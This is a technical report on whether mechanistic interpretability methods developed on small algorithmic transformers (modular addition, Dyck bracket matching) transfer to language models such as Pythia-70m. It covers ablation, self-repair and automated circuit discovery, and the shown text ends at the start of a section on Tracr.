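# Do interpretability methods developed on algorithmic transformers transfer to language models?

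## The two kinds of model, the methods, and what transfer means

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a neural network's internals how it computes its outputs. It is usually compared to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Most of the work is on transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. Researchers have explained very small transformers trained on exact tasks, such as addition or bracket matching, much more completely than models trained on ordinary text.

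Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) write in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* that if the same internal parts recur from model to model, insights from toy models carry over to large ones that nobody has examined, but if they do not, every model needs its own investigation, task by task. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) started with the simplest possible transformers and worked upwards, hoping to find patterns that would apply to larger ones.

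### Inside a transformer

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and can be whole numbers in an arithmetic model. An embedding matrix gives each token a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to.

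Each layer has two parts. The attention heads move information between positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. If $h_i^{l}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, then

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l},$$

where $a_i^{l}$ is the sum of what the heads add and $f_i^{l}$ is what the MLP adds. After the last layer an unembedding matrix turns the vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a standard function called softmax converts them into probabilities.

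A head first computes an attention pattern, a set of weights that sum to one over the current and earlier positions. It then takes a weighted average of information from those positions, multiplies it by another matrix, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The heads in a layer run in parallel and their outputs add up, so a researcher can remove one head's contribution without changing the rest of that layer.

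The residual stream has no built-in coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating it, together with every matrix that interacts with it, would not change the model's behaviour. Two models could therefore do the same computation even if their raw activations (the intermediate values they compute) look unrelated.

### Four methods

- Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, with its average, or with its value on another input, and measures what changes.
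- Circuit-finding looks for a subset of components and connections, the circuit, that carries out a given task, and tests its faithfulness, meaning how closely the circuit run alone reproduces the full model's behaviour.
- Probing trains a simple classifier, the probe, to read some variable (a word's part of speech, say) from the model's activations.
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each direction has a meaning a person can recognise.

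### Algorithmic models

An algorithmic model is a small transformer trained only on a task with an exact rule. Much of the literature is about two such tasks.

The first is addition modulo a prime, which works like addition on a clock face with a prime number of hours. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used the prime 113. The input has the form "a b =", with both numbers between 0 and 112, and the model outputs the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. For example, 100 and 50 add up to 150, so the right answer is 37. The researchers trained a one-layer model on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible inputs and tested it on the rest.

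The other task is bracket matching. A Dyck language is the set of strings in which brackets of several types open and close in the proper order, so "[()]" belongs to it and "([)]" does not. A single grammar rule generates the whole language. As *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) writes it,

$$X \to \epsilon \mid \langle_i X \rangle_i X,$$

which means that a valid string is either empty or consists of an opening bracket of type $i$, a valid string, the matching closing bracket and another valid string. The textbook way to check a string uses a stack. Each opening bracket goes on top of the pile, and each closing bracket takes the top one off and must match its type. The depth at any point is the number of brackets still open. Dyck-3 is the language with three bracket types, and most experiments put a limit on the depth.

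Nested brackets resemble language in some ways. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (2020) describes Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets, as the prototypes of hierarchical structure, the kind of nesting in which one clause sits inside another. The paper limits the depth because people rarely nest clauses in the middle of other clauses more than three deep.

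Both tasks are attractive because we know the right answer for every input and at least one algorithm that produces it, so we can check an explanation of the model. Nanda and colleagues concluded that their model adds by composing rotations around a circle at a handful of frequencies, and they tested this explanation more strictly than most explanations of language models have been tested. When they deleted those frequencies, performance fell to chance. When they deleted the other 95% instead, performance improved slightly.

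Knowing an algorithm that solves a task doesn't tell a researcher which algorithm the network learned. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) recounts that modular addition has at least two learnable solutions, "clock" and "pizza", and that one network can hold several in parallel. Models trained to recognize balanced brackets also vary. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on Dyck languages to at least 97% accuracy and found that their attention patterns typically did not look like a stack. They also proved that a model can solve the task with attention spread evenly over all positions. A researcher who looked for the textbook algorithm in the attention patterns could easily have missed what these models were doing.

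### Pythia-70m

In this report, a language model is a transformer trained to predict the next token of natural text. Our recurring example is Pythia-70m, one of a family of public models from the open research group EleutherAI. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, built the family for scientific study. They trained models ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (trained weights), all on the same data in the same order.

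Pythia-70m has six layers, a width of 512 and eight heads per layer, each of size 64. EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M* model card lists 70,426,624 parameters, of which 18,915,328 are outside the embedding and unembedding matrices. The two matrices therefore hold 51,511,296 parameters, about 73% of the model. Circuit analysis mostly studies the remaining parameters, roughly 3.2 million per layer.

The training text was the Pile, an 825-gibibyte English collection from 22 sources, including academic papers, web pages, books, subtitles and computer code. Training ran for 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each, or 300 billion tokens in all. EleutherAI saved 154 checkpoints, so researchers can see when a mechanism appears. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine further training runs at each of five sizes, including this one. Each run has its own seed, which sets the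 random starting weights and the order of the data. With ten runs, a researcher can check whether a finding holds across seeds or appears in only one run.

Pythia-70m is a weak model. Biderman and colleagues report that it scores 18.5% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage from its wider context, while the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model scores 70.5%. On WinoGrande, where each question has two possible answers, Pythia-70m scores 52.8%, close to chance. Its model card lists 25.9% on MMLU, a four-option exam on which guessing gives 25%, and 0.3% on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems.

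It also got worse late in training. Its LAMBADA score was 21.4% after 93,000 steps, three percentage points higher than at the end. Van der Wal and colleagues see a similar drop across their smaller models and link it to "saturation", in which the model's narrow vectors are a poor fit for its large output matrix.

This weakness complicates negative results. If a mechanism from an algorithmic model is missing in Pythia-70m, language models may do the task differently, or Pythia-70m may be unable to do it. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) chose four tasks simple enough for small models, yet Pythia-70m was still the only size that tended to finish with lower performance than the rest. It is therefore worth checking that Pythia-70m can do a task before studying how it does it.

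### Three senses of transfer

"Do the methods transfer?" can mean at least three things, and they come apart.

- Transfer of the method: the technique still gives valid answers on the new model. An ablation still identifies the components that matter, and a circuit still passes its faithfulness test.
- Transfer of the mechanism: the technique finds the same thing in both models, such as the same way of adding or of copying.
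- Transfer of general conclusions: broad lessons from one kind of model hold for the other, for example that circuits are small or that each head has one job.

A method can transfer to a new model even when its findings do not. Tigges and colleagues looked in the Pythia language models for the circuits that complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier work on another language model, GPT-2 small, had described copy-suppression heads, which lower the probability of words that have already appeared. These heads hurt performance in GPT-2 small because they lower the probability of the correct name, but they help in the Pythia models, where they lower the probability of the wrong one. Circuit analysis worked in both cases but found that the same type of head had opposite effects, even though the comparison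 involved only language models.

A mechanism can also transfer when the method used to find it does not. One step in the analysis of modular addition was to break down the model's outputs on all 12,769 inputs into waves. Nobody can list all the inputs of a language model, so that exact procedure couldn't be used even if the language model added numbers in the same way.

Mechanism transfer also depends on what counts as "the same". Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that the field has no settled principles for this and proposes five respects in which circuits in two models could correspond:

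- function: the components do the same job;
- development: they appear at a similar point in training;
- position: they sit at a similar depth;
- relations: they connect to other components in a similar way;
- configuration: they occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights.

The answers can differ for a single component. Trott followed heads that attend to the immediately preceding token across seeds of four Pythia sizes, including 70m. The heads emerged at around 1,000 training steps in nearly every run, but their position varied much more. Some of these respects hardly apply when we compare an algorithmic model with Pythia-70m. A one-layer model has no middle layers, and 1,000 steps on a few thousand sums are not comparable with 1,000 steps on the Pile. Function and relations are probably the only respects in which the two models can be usefully compared.

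General conclusions, such as the claim that circuits are small, need care for a different reason. Tigges and colleagues note that circuits in language models often contain less than 5% of the connections. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) ran an automated circuit search on a two-layer Dyck-3 model that kept six of the eight attention heads. Although the units differ, we should expect the circuit to take up a larger share of the Dyck-3 model, because a model with a single task has nothing else to use its heads for. "Small" describes a task's share of everything the model does, so a single-task model is a poor test of the claim.

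### What differs at once

Algorithmic models and language models differ in many ways at once. The table compares Nanda and colleagues' addition model and McCann's bracket model with Pythia-70m. The addition model's parameter count is calculated from its dimensions.

| | Modular addition | Dyck-3 | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | about 226,000 | 104,448 | 70,426,624 |
| Layers | 1 | 2 | 6 |
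| Width | 128 | 64 | 512 |
| Heads per layer × head size | 4 × 32 | 4 × 16 | 8 × 64 |
| Rescaling of the residual stream | none | RMSNorm | LayerNorm |
| Order of attention and MLP | one after the other | one after the other | in parallel |
| Tokens in use | 114 | 9 | about 50,000 |
| Longest input | 3 tokens | 64 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| Training data | 30% of all inputs, repeated 40,000 times | generated bracket strings | 300 billion tokens, just under one pass |
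| Output | the sum | bracket type, depth, validity | the next token |
| Does the input fix the right output? | yes | yes | rarely |
| Is a correct algorithm known? | yes | yes | no |

Any of these rows could produce a difference in results with no help from language.

The obvious differences are size and depth. Pythia-70m has about 670 times as many parameters as the bracket model, and its six layers provide more places where each step of a computation can happen.

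A less obvious architectural difference is the order in which attention heads and MLPs run. In the addition model, each MLP receives the output of the heads in its own layer, so one layer can gather two numbers and then combine them. In Pythia, the heads and MLP in each layer run in parallel from the same input, so the same two steps need two layers. Someone who found addition spread over more layers in Pythia might attribute this to natural language when it was an effect of the parallel design. Biderman and colleagues used that design at every model size for consistency, although the usual advice was against it for models below 6 billion parameters.

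The two kinds of model also differ in how many tasks they perform. Nanda and colleagues studied one task solved by one circuit, and they contrast this with larger models, which use more and larger circuits for harder problems. A component of Pythia-70m may be part of many such circuits, so removing it can cause damage unrelated to the task under study.

Whether a task is deterministic is separate from whether it is algorithmic or linguistic, as two versions of the bracket task show. McCann trained a model to report the type, depth and validity at each position, all of which the input determines. Wen and colleagues trained theirs to predict the next bracket, which the input only partly determines. The next bracket must open at depth zero and close at the maximum depth, but in between it can do either. Its type is certain only if it closes. The prediction task therefore had some of the uncertainty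 of language modeling, even though the rule behind the data was fully known.

The last difference, known ground truth, affects the tests more than the models. Researchers can check the addition model against the correct answer for every possible input. To test a circuit in Pythia, they write prompts for one narrow behaviour (70 for the John-and-Mary task) and compare the circuit with the full model, because nobody knows the correct algorithm. If explanations look cleaner in algorithmic models, part of the reason may be that the two kinds of model are tested differently.

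McCann applied several of the same measurements to the bracket model and to nine seeds of Pythia-70m. A change of method therefore cannot explain any difference between the results, but the two kinds of model still differ in every row of the table. Agreement is easier to interpret, because a result that holds in both kinds of model probably does not depend on any one of those differences. To explain a disagreement, researchers need models that differ in fewer respects, and they need several seeds of each kind, because two runs of the same small model can arrive at different solutions.

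## Removing components and measuring the damage

Ablation, or overwriting a component's output, is the most direct way to test whether a model needs that component. If $a_c(x)$ is what component $c$ writes on input $x$, and $M$ is a score such as the logit of the right answer, then

$$\text{damage} = M(x) - M(x \mid a_c \leftarrow \tilde{a}),$$

where $\tilde{a}$ is the replacement value. Three replacements are common:

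- Zero ablation: $\tilde{a} = 0$.
- Mean ablation: $\tilde{a} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_c(x_j)$, the component's average over $N$ reference inputs.
- Resample ablation: $\tilde{a} = a_c(x')$, the component's output on some other input $x'$.

Suppose a head writes the same vector on every prompt, and later layers depend on it. Zero ablation will break the model, but mean ablation will have no effect, because the average is that same vector. Zero ablation therefore tests whether the model needs the head's output at all, while mean ablation tests whether it needs that output to vary with the input. Resample ablation can test something narrower. If $x'$ is the John-and-Mary sentence with the two names swapped, only the information about the names changes, so any damage shows that the head was carrying some of that information.

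All three methods can put the model into a state that no real input would produce, which may cause some of the damage. Zeroing is often the harshest. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed a late head from Pythia-160M and looked at the tokens where it mattered most. The residual stream shrank on 100% of those tokens under zero ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 90.66% under resample ablation. Mean ablation replaces the output of a head that sometimes copies "Mary" and sometimes "John" with a blend that the head may never produce. Resample ablation inserts a real output, but from a different sentence, so it may conflict with the rest of the stream. The result also depends on which sentence the researcher picks. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, averaged over 15 alternatives for each prompt because single replacements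 were too noisy.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three on one scale. They take a neuron's activation on a true statement and on a false version of the same statement. If $m$ is the midpoint of the two values and $\Delta$ is the other statement's value minus this one's, then replacing the activation with $v$ is a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

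A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint between its values on the true and false statements, and −1 swaps in its value from the opposite statement. If a neuron's activation is 10 on the true statement and 6 on the false one, resampling from the false statement is a dose of −1, but setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −4, far outside the range the two statements produce. For a neuron with values 4 and 0, which differ by the same amount, zeroing is a dose of only −1.

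### A model that comes apart cleanly

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer with three heads on ordinary addition with carries. Given "54321+77779=", it writes 132100 one digit at a time from the left. Carries travel from the right, so the model has to compute whether a carry is coming before it writes each digit.

The researchers first listed what any correct addition method must do: add each column modulo 10, identify which columns produce a carry, and identify which sum to exactly 9, because those pass on a carry from the right. They then removed components and recorded which answer digits the model predicted less accurately. The table gives the results for a second model, trained from a different seed, which they report behaved like the first.

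| Removed | Hundred thousands | Ten thousands | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 0 | affected | affected | affected | affected | affected | – |
| Head 1 | affected | affected | affected | affected | affected | affected |
| Head 2 | affected | affected | affected | affected | – | – |
| MLP | affected | affected | affected | affected | affected | affected |

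The number of heads that matter for each digit follows the arithmetic. The units digit needs only the sum of its own column, and only one head matters. The tens digit also needs the carry from the units, and two heads matter. From the hundreds up, the model uses information from two columns back, and all three heads matter.

The losses show the same pattern. On questions without carries, removing the head that sums the column raised the average loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while removing either of the others raised it only to 0.08. The paper identifies the summing head inconsistently, as the third head in the main text and as head 1 in an appendix table, where the loss is 4.712. Head 1 fits the digit table better because it is the only head that affects the units.

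This explanation also predicted that the model would make mistakes when a carry has to pass through more than one column that sums to 9. Looking two columns back is enough for 45 + 55 but not for 445 + 555. The model did well on the simple cases and had high loss on longer chains of carries.

Some of the tidiness came from the set-up. Quirke and Barez could train the model with two, three or four heads, and they chose three because the attention patterns were easiest to read. With two heads, each seemed to do several jobs, and with four, two heads seemed to share one job. Disabling the heads at any one of six token positions mostly spoiled only the next digit. This reflects the architecture more than addition, because a one-layer model has no later attention layer to carry a result to another position, so whatever it computes at a position can only affect the token it predicts there.

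Ablation also doesn't reveal what the MLP does. Removing the MLP affects every digit, which shows only that the model needs it. The researchers think it is a 60-entry lookup table (2 × 3 × 10) that combines the three heads' results, but they acknowledge that they have not shown this experimentally.

The same general pattern appeared in more models. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2024) compared 46 small models that varied in seed, depth, number of digits and operation, and found that the accurate ones shared the same basic circuit structure.

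### When the rest of the model responds

The heads of a one-layer model run in parallel, so removing one does not change the output of the others. In a language model, every later layer takes the altered residual stream as input, so its output may change too.

Suppose a head adds 3 logits to the right answer. A researcher removes it and expects the logit to fall by 3. But a backup head, which had been contributing nothing, now adds 2. The logit falls by only 1, so the head gets an ablation score of 1. Rushing and Nanda measure the gap as

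$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where DE is the head's direct effect, the amount that its own output adds to the logit. In the example, self-repair is −1 − (−3) = 2.

Researchers first noticed backup heads in GPT-2 small, on the John-and-Mary task. McGrath and colleagues then measured compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". When they replaced the output of attention layer 18, layer 20 contributed more than before. They named this the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which normally push down the leading answer, also compensated by pushing it down less after the ablation. These responses were strongest at the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logits, close to the two-thirds in the example above. DeepMind had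 trained this model without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout, one suggested cause, can't explain the compensation here.

Rushing and Nanda studied single heads on ordinary text, including every head in Pythia-1B over a million tokens of the Pile. They found self-repair in many late heads across several model families, but it was incomplete and very noisy. For the same head, it could be near zero on one token and larger than the head's whole effect on another, so that removing the head improved the prediction. They also observed informally that induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier, and heads that attend to the previous token did not seem to be repaired.

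Part of the repair needs no backup at all. Before the final logits, LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its size. If removing a head shrinks the stream, the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything left in the stream gets amplified. For a head in the last layer of a Pythia model, where nothing else can respond,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

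If a head supplies 0.5 of the correct answer's logit of 15, and removing it shrinks the residual stream by about 2%, LayerNorm scales up what remains by about 2%. The rescaling adds 0.30 to the original logit, and losing the head's rescaled contribution subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they call the figure directional rather than precise. Nanda and colleagues' modular addition model has no LayerNorm, so this effect cannot alter its ablation scores.

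A more basic dispute is whether removing a component activates anything else. Ahmad and colleagues argue that most apparent repair comes from counterweights, components that already oppose the signal in the intact model and stop opposing it when it is removed. They tested this by intervening on neurons and other directions at graded doses in four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of 81 downstream directions, 68 responded in proportion to the dose, 52 of them in opposition. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the response at intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each direction's range.

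Ablating only the head cannot distinguish a backup from a counterweight. The table shows the correct answer's logit when a head adds 3 to it and one other component responds to the head.

| The other component | Neither removed | Head removed | Other removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup: adds 2 only if the head is missing | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Counterweight: subtracts two-thirds of what the head adds | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

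In both rows, removing the head lowers the output by 1 logit, and the formula gives a self-repair of 2. With a backup, this drop understates the head's contribution by 2 logits. With a counterweight, it is a fair measure of the head's net contribution, because the pair added only 1 logit in the intact model. Removing both components distinguishes the cases, because the drop is then 3 logits with a backup and 1 with a counterweight.

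The dose experiments are good evidence that counterweights explain much of self-repair, but they don't show that counterweights explain all of it. Most of the evidence comes from one true-or-false task, and the researchers selected the 81 directions for their links to words about truth and falsity. In GPT-2 small, only seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the rule.

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that on ordinary text, each layer in five of seven model families tends to write a vector that partly cancels what the previous layer wrote. The cancellation therefore occurs even without ablation. It grew when they scaled up the earlier layer's output and weakened when they scaled it down. When they removed that output completely, the next layer often wrote in its direction instead. But the cancellation was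 absent in GPT-2, the family in which researchers first found backup heads, so it can't be the only source of self-repair. Pythia was not among the seven families.

The best evidence for Pythia comes from *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026), which studied the John-and-Mary task in six Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In each model, the researchers removed enough of the heads that retrieve the correct name to take away 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The 410-million-parameter model ended about 0.05 logits above where it started, while the 12-billion-parameter model recovered only about 0.12 logits, leaving a loss of 0.38.

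Most of the difference came from copy-suppression heads. In the intact 410-million-parameter model, these heads lowered the correct name's advantage by about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the largest model, so the smaller model had more suppression for the ablation to remove. This seems to conflict with Tigges and colleagues' finding that copy-suppression heads help Pythia models on the same task, although the two research groups may have identified different heads.

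Self-repair therefore doesn't simply grow with model size. A one-layer addition model has almost nothing that could repair a missing head, the 410-million-parameter Pythia model repaired all of the damage, and the 12-billion-parameter model repaired about a quarter. Pythia-70m is between the first two in size. The trend among the Pythia models suggests that it would repair strongly, but its six layers leave few components to do the repairing, so researchers need to measure its self-repair directly.

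### Circuits that every task needs

Self-repair can make an important component look unimportant. Conversely, removing a component can have a large effect even if that component doesn't specifically perform the task under study.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this in five models: Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3 4B. They used six tasks:

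- two-digit addition;
- Boolean logic, such as "true and (false or true)";
- the John-and-Mary task;
- multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage;
- the easy and challenge versions of ARC, a set of school science questions.

For each task, they scored every head and MLP on 1,000 examples, using two gradient-based estimates of the effect of ablation. They defined the circuit as the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. They then zeroed the circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new questions. As a control, they zeroed a random set with the same number of heads and MLPs.

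The circuits passed that control. With the first scoring method, removing a circuit eliminated 56% more of the model's original accuracy than removing the random set, averaged over models and tasks. With the second, the difference was 11%. But when the researchers tested each circuit's removal on the other tasks, they found that the circuits were mostly not task-specific. Removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, or 5.4 points more with the second method. Mean ablation, which replaces activations with their averages instead of zeros, gave similar gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points, so the result isn't explained by zeroing being too harsh.

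Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were much more specific, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points. But they varied from example to example. Neurons shared by at least half the examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, compared with 89% or 78% for whole components.

In Llama-3.2-3B, all six task circuits shared 17 components: 14 MLPs and three attention heads. Li and Subramani checked where the heads attended in 16 prompts per task:

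- L4H10 (head 10 of layer 4) sent 76% of its attention to the marker that opens the text, which makes it an attention sink.
- L15H18 sent 74% to the body of the prompt and often picked out the important tokens: the digits in addition, the names in the John-and-Mary task.
- L9H21 split its attention about evenly between the opening marker and the body.

A study of only one of these tasks could have listed all three heads as part of a circuit specific to that task, such as "the addition circuit" or "the name circuit". L15H18 looks like a general-purpose head that finds whatever the question is about, although attention patterns don't show what a head contributes. The 14 shared MLPs remain unexplained.

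When the researchers removed only the components that were in the addition circuit and not in the circuit they compared it with, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25%. For each of the other five tasks, removing the equivalent components damaged other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. This is a small sign that an exact task can have its own components inside a language model, but a single arithmetic task isn't enough to tell whether exactness is the reason.

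### Making the scores comparable

In Quirke and Barez's one-layer model, an ablation score comes close to measuring what a head does, as long as the test questions require that head. The two carry heads looked almost useless on questions without carries. In a language model, a small drop in performance may mean that the head is unimportant, that a backup has replaced it, or that another component was counteracting it. A large drop shows that the model depends on the component, but doesn't show which tasks it is needed for.

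Rushing and Nanda partly defend using ablation to find circuits. A few components matter far more than the rest, so even a head whose importance is badly underestimated will usually still stand out. Ablation is less reliable for judging borderline components or comparing exact effect sizes between an algorithmic model and Pythia-70m. Such a comparison requires replacing ablated activations in the same way in both models, along with some further controls. Measuring damage as a share of intact performance is also safer than using raw loss, because natural text is less predictable than sums.

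Removing a random set of components the same size as the circuit shows how much damage any removal of that size would do. Li and Subramani also tested OLMo-2-1B, which has 272 components. Late in training, removing random sets did as much damage on the colour questions as removing the 10% circuit. This control gets weaker as models get smaller. Pythia-70m has 48 heads and 6 MLPs, so a 10% circuit is about five components. If two of them are MLPs, the control has to remove two of the remaining four MLPs. The addition model has only three heads and an MLP, too few for a meaningful random set.

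Single heads are easier to match with baselines. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compared heads involved in distinguishing the meanings of ambiguous words with baseline heads in Pythia-14M. Removing the target heads did measurably more harm than removing the baseline heads. One target head mattered more early in training and another later, so the result can also depend on the checkpoint.

Testing the model on other tasks after removing a component shows whether the damage is specific. A model trained only on addition has no other tasks, but other digits and other types of question can serve the same purpose. The head that affects the units digit does a different job from the head that doesn't, but a single overall loss would not show this. The equivalent for Pythia-70m is to remove a proposed circuit and test several unrelated behaviours that the intact model can perform.

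Joint ablation can reveal components that back each other up. If removing two heads together does much more damage than the sum of removing each alone, one was probably compensating for the other. The joint damage can also be smaller than the sum. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removed the five strongest induction heads from GPT-2 and Pythia models, then the rest of a larger group containing them, then the whole group. In the four models where the five heads mattered on their own, the damage from the two partial removals added up to well over the damage from removing the whole group. We would expect this if both parts are needed for the same job, since removing either one already disrupts it. Adding up single-head scores would then overstate the group's effect, whereas it understates the effect when heads back each other up.

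## Searching for circuits and checking them against known answers

Removing components one by one is practical in a model with three heads and an MLP. But a circuit also includes the connections between components, and a language model has far more of those. Every component reads from the residual stream, so it has a connection, or edge, from every component before it. In Pythia-70m, each of a layer's nine components (eight heads and an MLP) can read from the embedding and from every component in earlier layers. Including the edges into the final output, the model has 1,324 edges. By the same count, Quirke and Barez's addition model has 12 and McCann's bracket model has 54.

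These totals depend on how finely researchers divide the model. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges in one common count, while Pythia-160M, with the same number of layers and heads, has 11,467 in another. The GPT-2 count includes three separate inputs for each head, two for computing its attention pattern and one for the information it moves. Pythia also has no edges from heads to the MLP in the same layer, because they run in parallel.

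### Removing edges one at a time

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the search for circuits with an algorithm called ACDC. ACDC takes a graph of the model, clean prompts that produce the behaviour, matching corrupted prompts that do not, and a threshold $\tau$.

One of their test cases was the greater-than task. Given "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 41. The corrupted prompt changes 1741 to 1701, which removes the constraint but leaves the rest of the sentence alone. ACDC then works backwards from the output:

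1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store what every edge carries.
2. Start with the full graph, and go to the output node.
3. Take one edge into that node and replace what it carries with the stored corrupted value.
4. If the output barely changes, leave the edge corrupted for good. Otherwise restore it.
5. After testing every edge into the node, move to the node before it, and continue back to the input.

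"Barely changes" has an exact meaning. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are identical. If $G$ is the full model, $H$ the current circuit and $H_{\text{new}}$ the circuit without the edge, ACDC removes the edge when

$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau.$$

Suppose the circuit's divergence is 0.100 and removing an edge raises it to 0.104. With a threshold of $\tau = 0.01$, the search removes the edge because the increase is only 0.004, and the next comparison starts from 0.104. A higher threshold allows more removals, so it gives a smaller circuit that reproduces the model less closely.

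The order in which ACDC tests edges can also affect which circuit it finds. If two edges carry the same information, removing either one alone changes little, so ACDC deletes whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other.

On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. It was worse at finding components that work against the right answer, such as the copy-suppression heads in GPT-2 small. On the John-and-Mary task, it recovered such components only at very small thresholds.

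### Estimating every removal at once

ACDC runs the model again for every edge it tests. Attribution patching replaces those runs with an estimate. Let $L(e)$ be the value of some metric, such as the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", when an edge carries the activation $e$. We want to know how $L$ changes when the edge carries its corrupted value instead of its clean one. A Taylor expansion around the clean value gives

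$$L(e_{\text{corr}}) = L(e_{\text{clean}}) + (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top \nabla L(e_{\text{clean}}) + \text{higher-order terms}.$$

Dropping the higher-order terms leaves

$$L(e_{\text{corr}}) - L(e_{\text{clean}}) \approx (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top \nabla L(e_{\text{clean}}).$$

The estimate is the change in the activation multiplied by the gradient of the metric at the clean value. Computing it for every edge takes two forward passes, one clean and one corrupted, to get the activations, and one backward pass to get the gradients. One backward pass is enough because each component's input is a sum, so every edge into it shares the same gradient.

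Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, turned attribution patching into a search method called edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP scores every edge and keeps the $k$ edges with the largest absolute scores.

EAP's estimates can be poor. In the docstring task, a small transformer fills in the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation. Syed and colleagues compared the estimated effects with the measured ones on this task and found a weak correlation ($R^2 = 0.27$). EAP can still find circuits if it ranks roughly the right edges highest.

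EAP fails badly when the slope at the clean value is zero. For example, suppose a toy model has a single input $x$, with $L = x$ up to 5 and $L = 5$ from there on. If the clean input is 10 and the corrupted input is 0, the true change in $L$ is −5, but EAP estimates no change because the curve is flat at 10. KL divergence always causes this problem because it is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has been corrupted, so its slope there is zero for every edge.

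Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, proposed a remedy, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). Instead of taking the slope only at the clean prompt, it averages the slope at $m$ points on the way there from the corrupted prompt. If $x$ and $x'$ are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, and $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are what component $u$ writes on each, the score of the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

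$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{v} L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right),$$

where $\nabla_v$ is the gradient with respect to the input of $v$. With five steps, the toy model's slopes at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, and the estimate is −4, close to the true −5.

Hanna and colleagues compared the two methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They measured faithfulness as

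$$\frac{m_C - b'}{b - b'},$$

where $m_C$ is the circuit's score and $b$ and $b'$ are the full model's scores on clean and corrupted prompts. A value of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the model. EAP-IG's circuits were as faithful as EAP's or more so on every task, even though both methods' circuits shared most of their components with the ones researchers had found by hand. A circuit can contain nearly all the expected heads and still not do the task.

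### Models whose circuit is known

A circuit found by hand is a weak standard for testing a search method, because the people who found it may have missed edges or included useless ones. Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, provides a better standard. It translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the circuit is known before any search begins.

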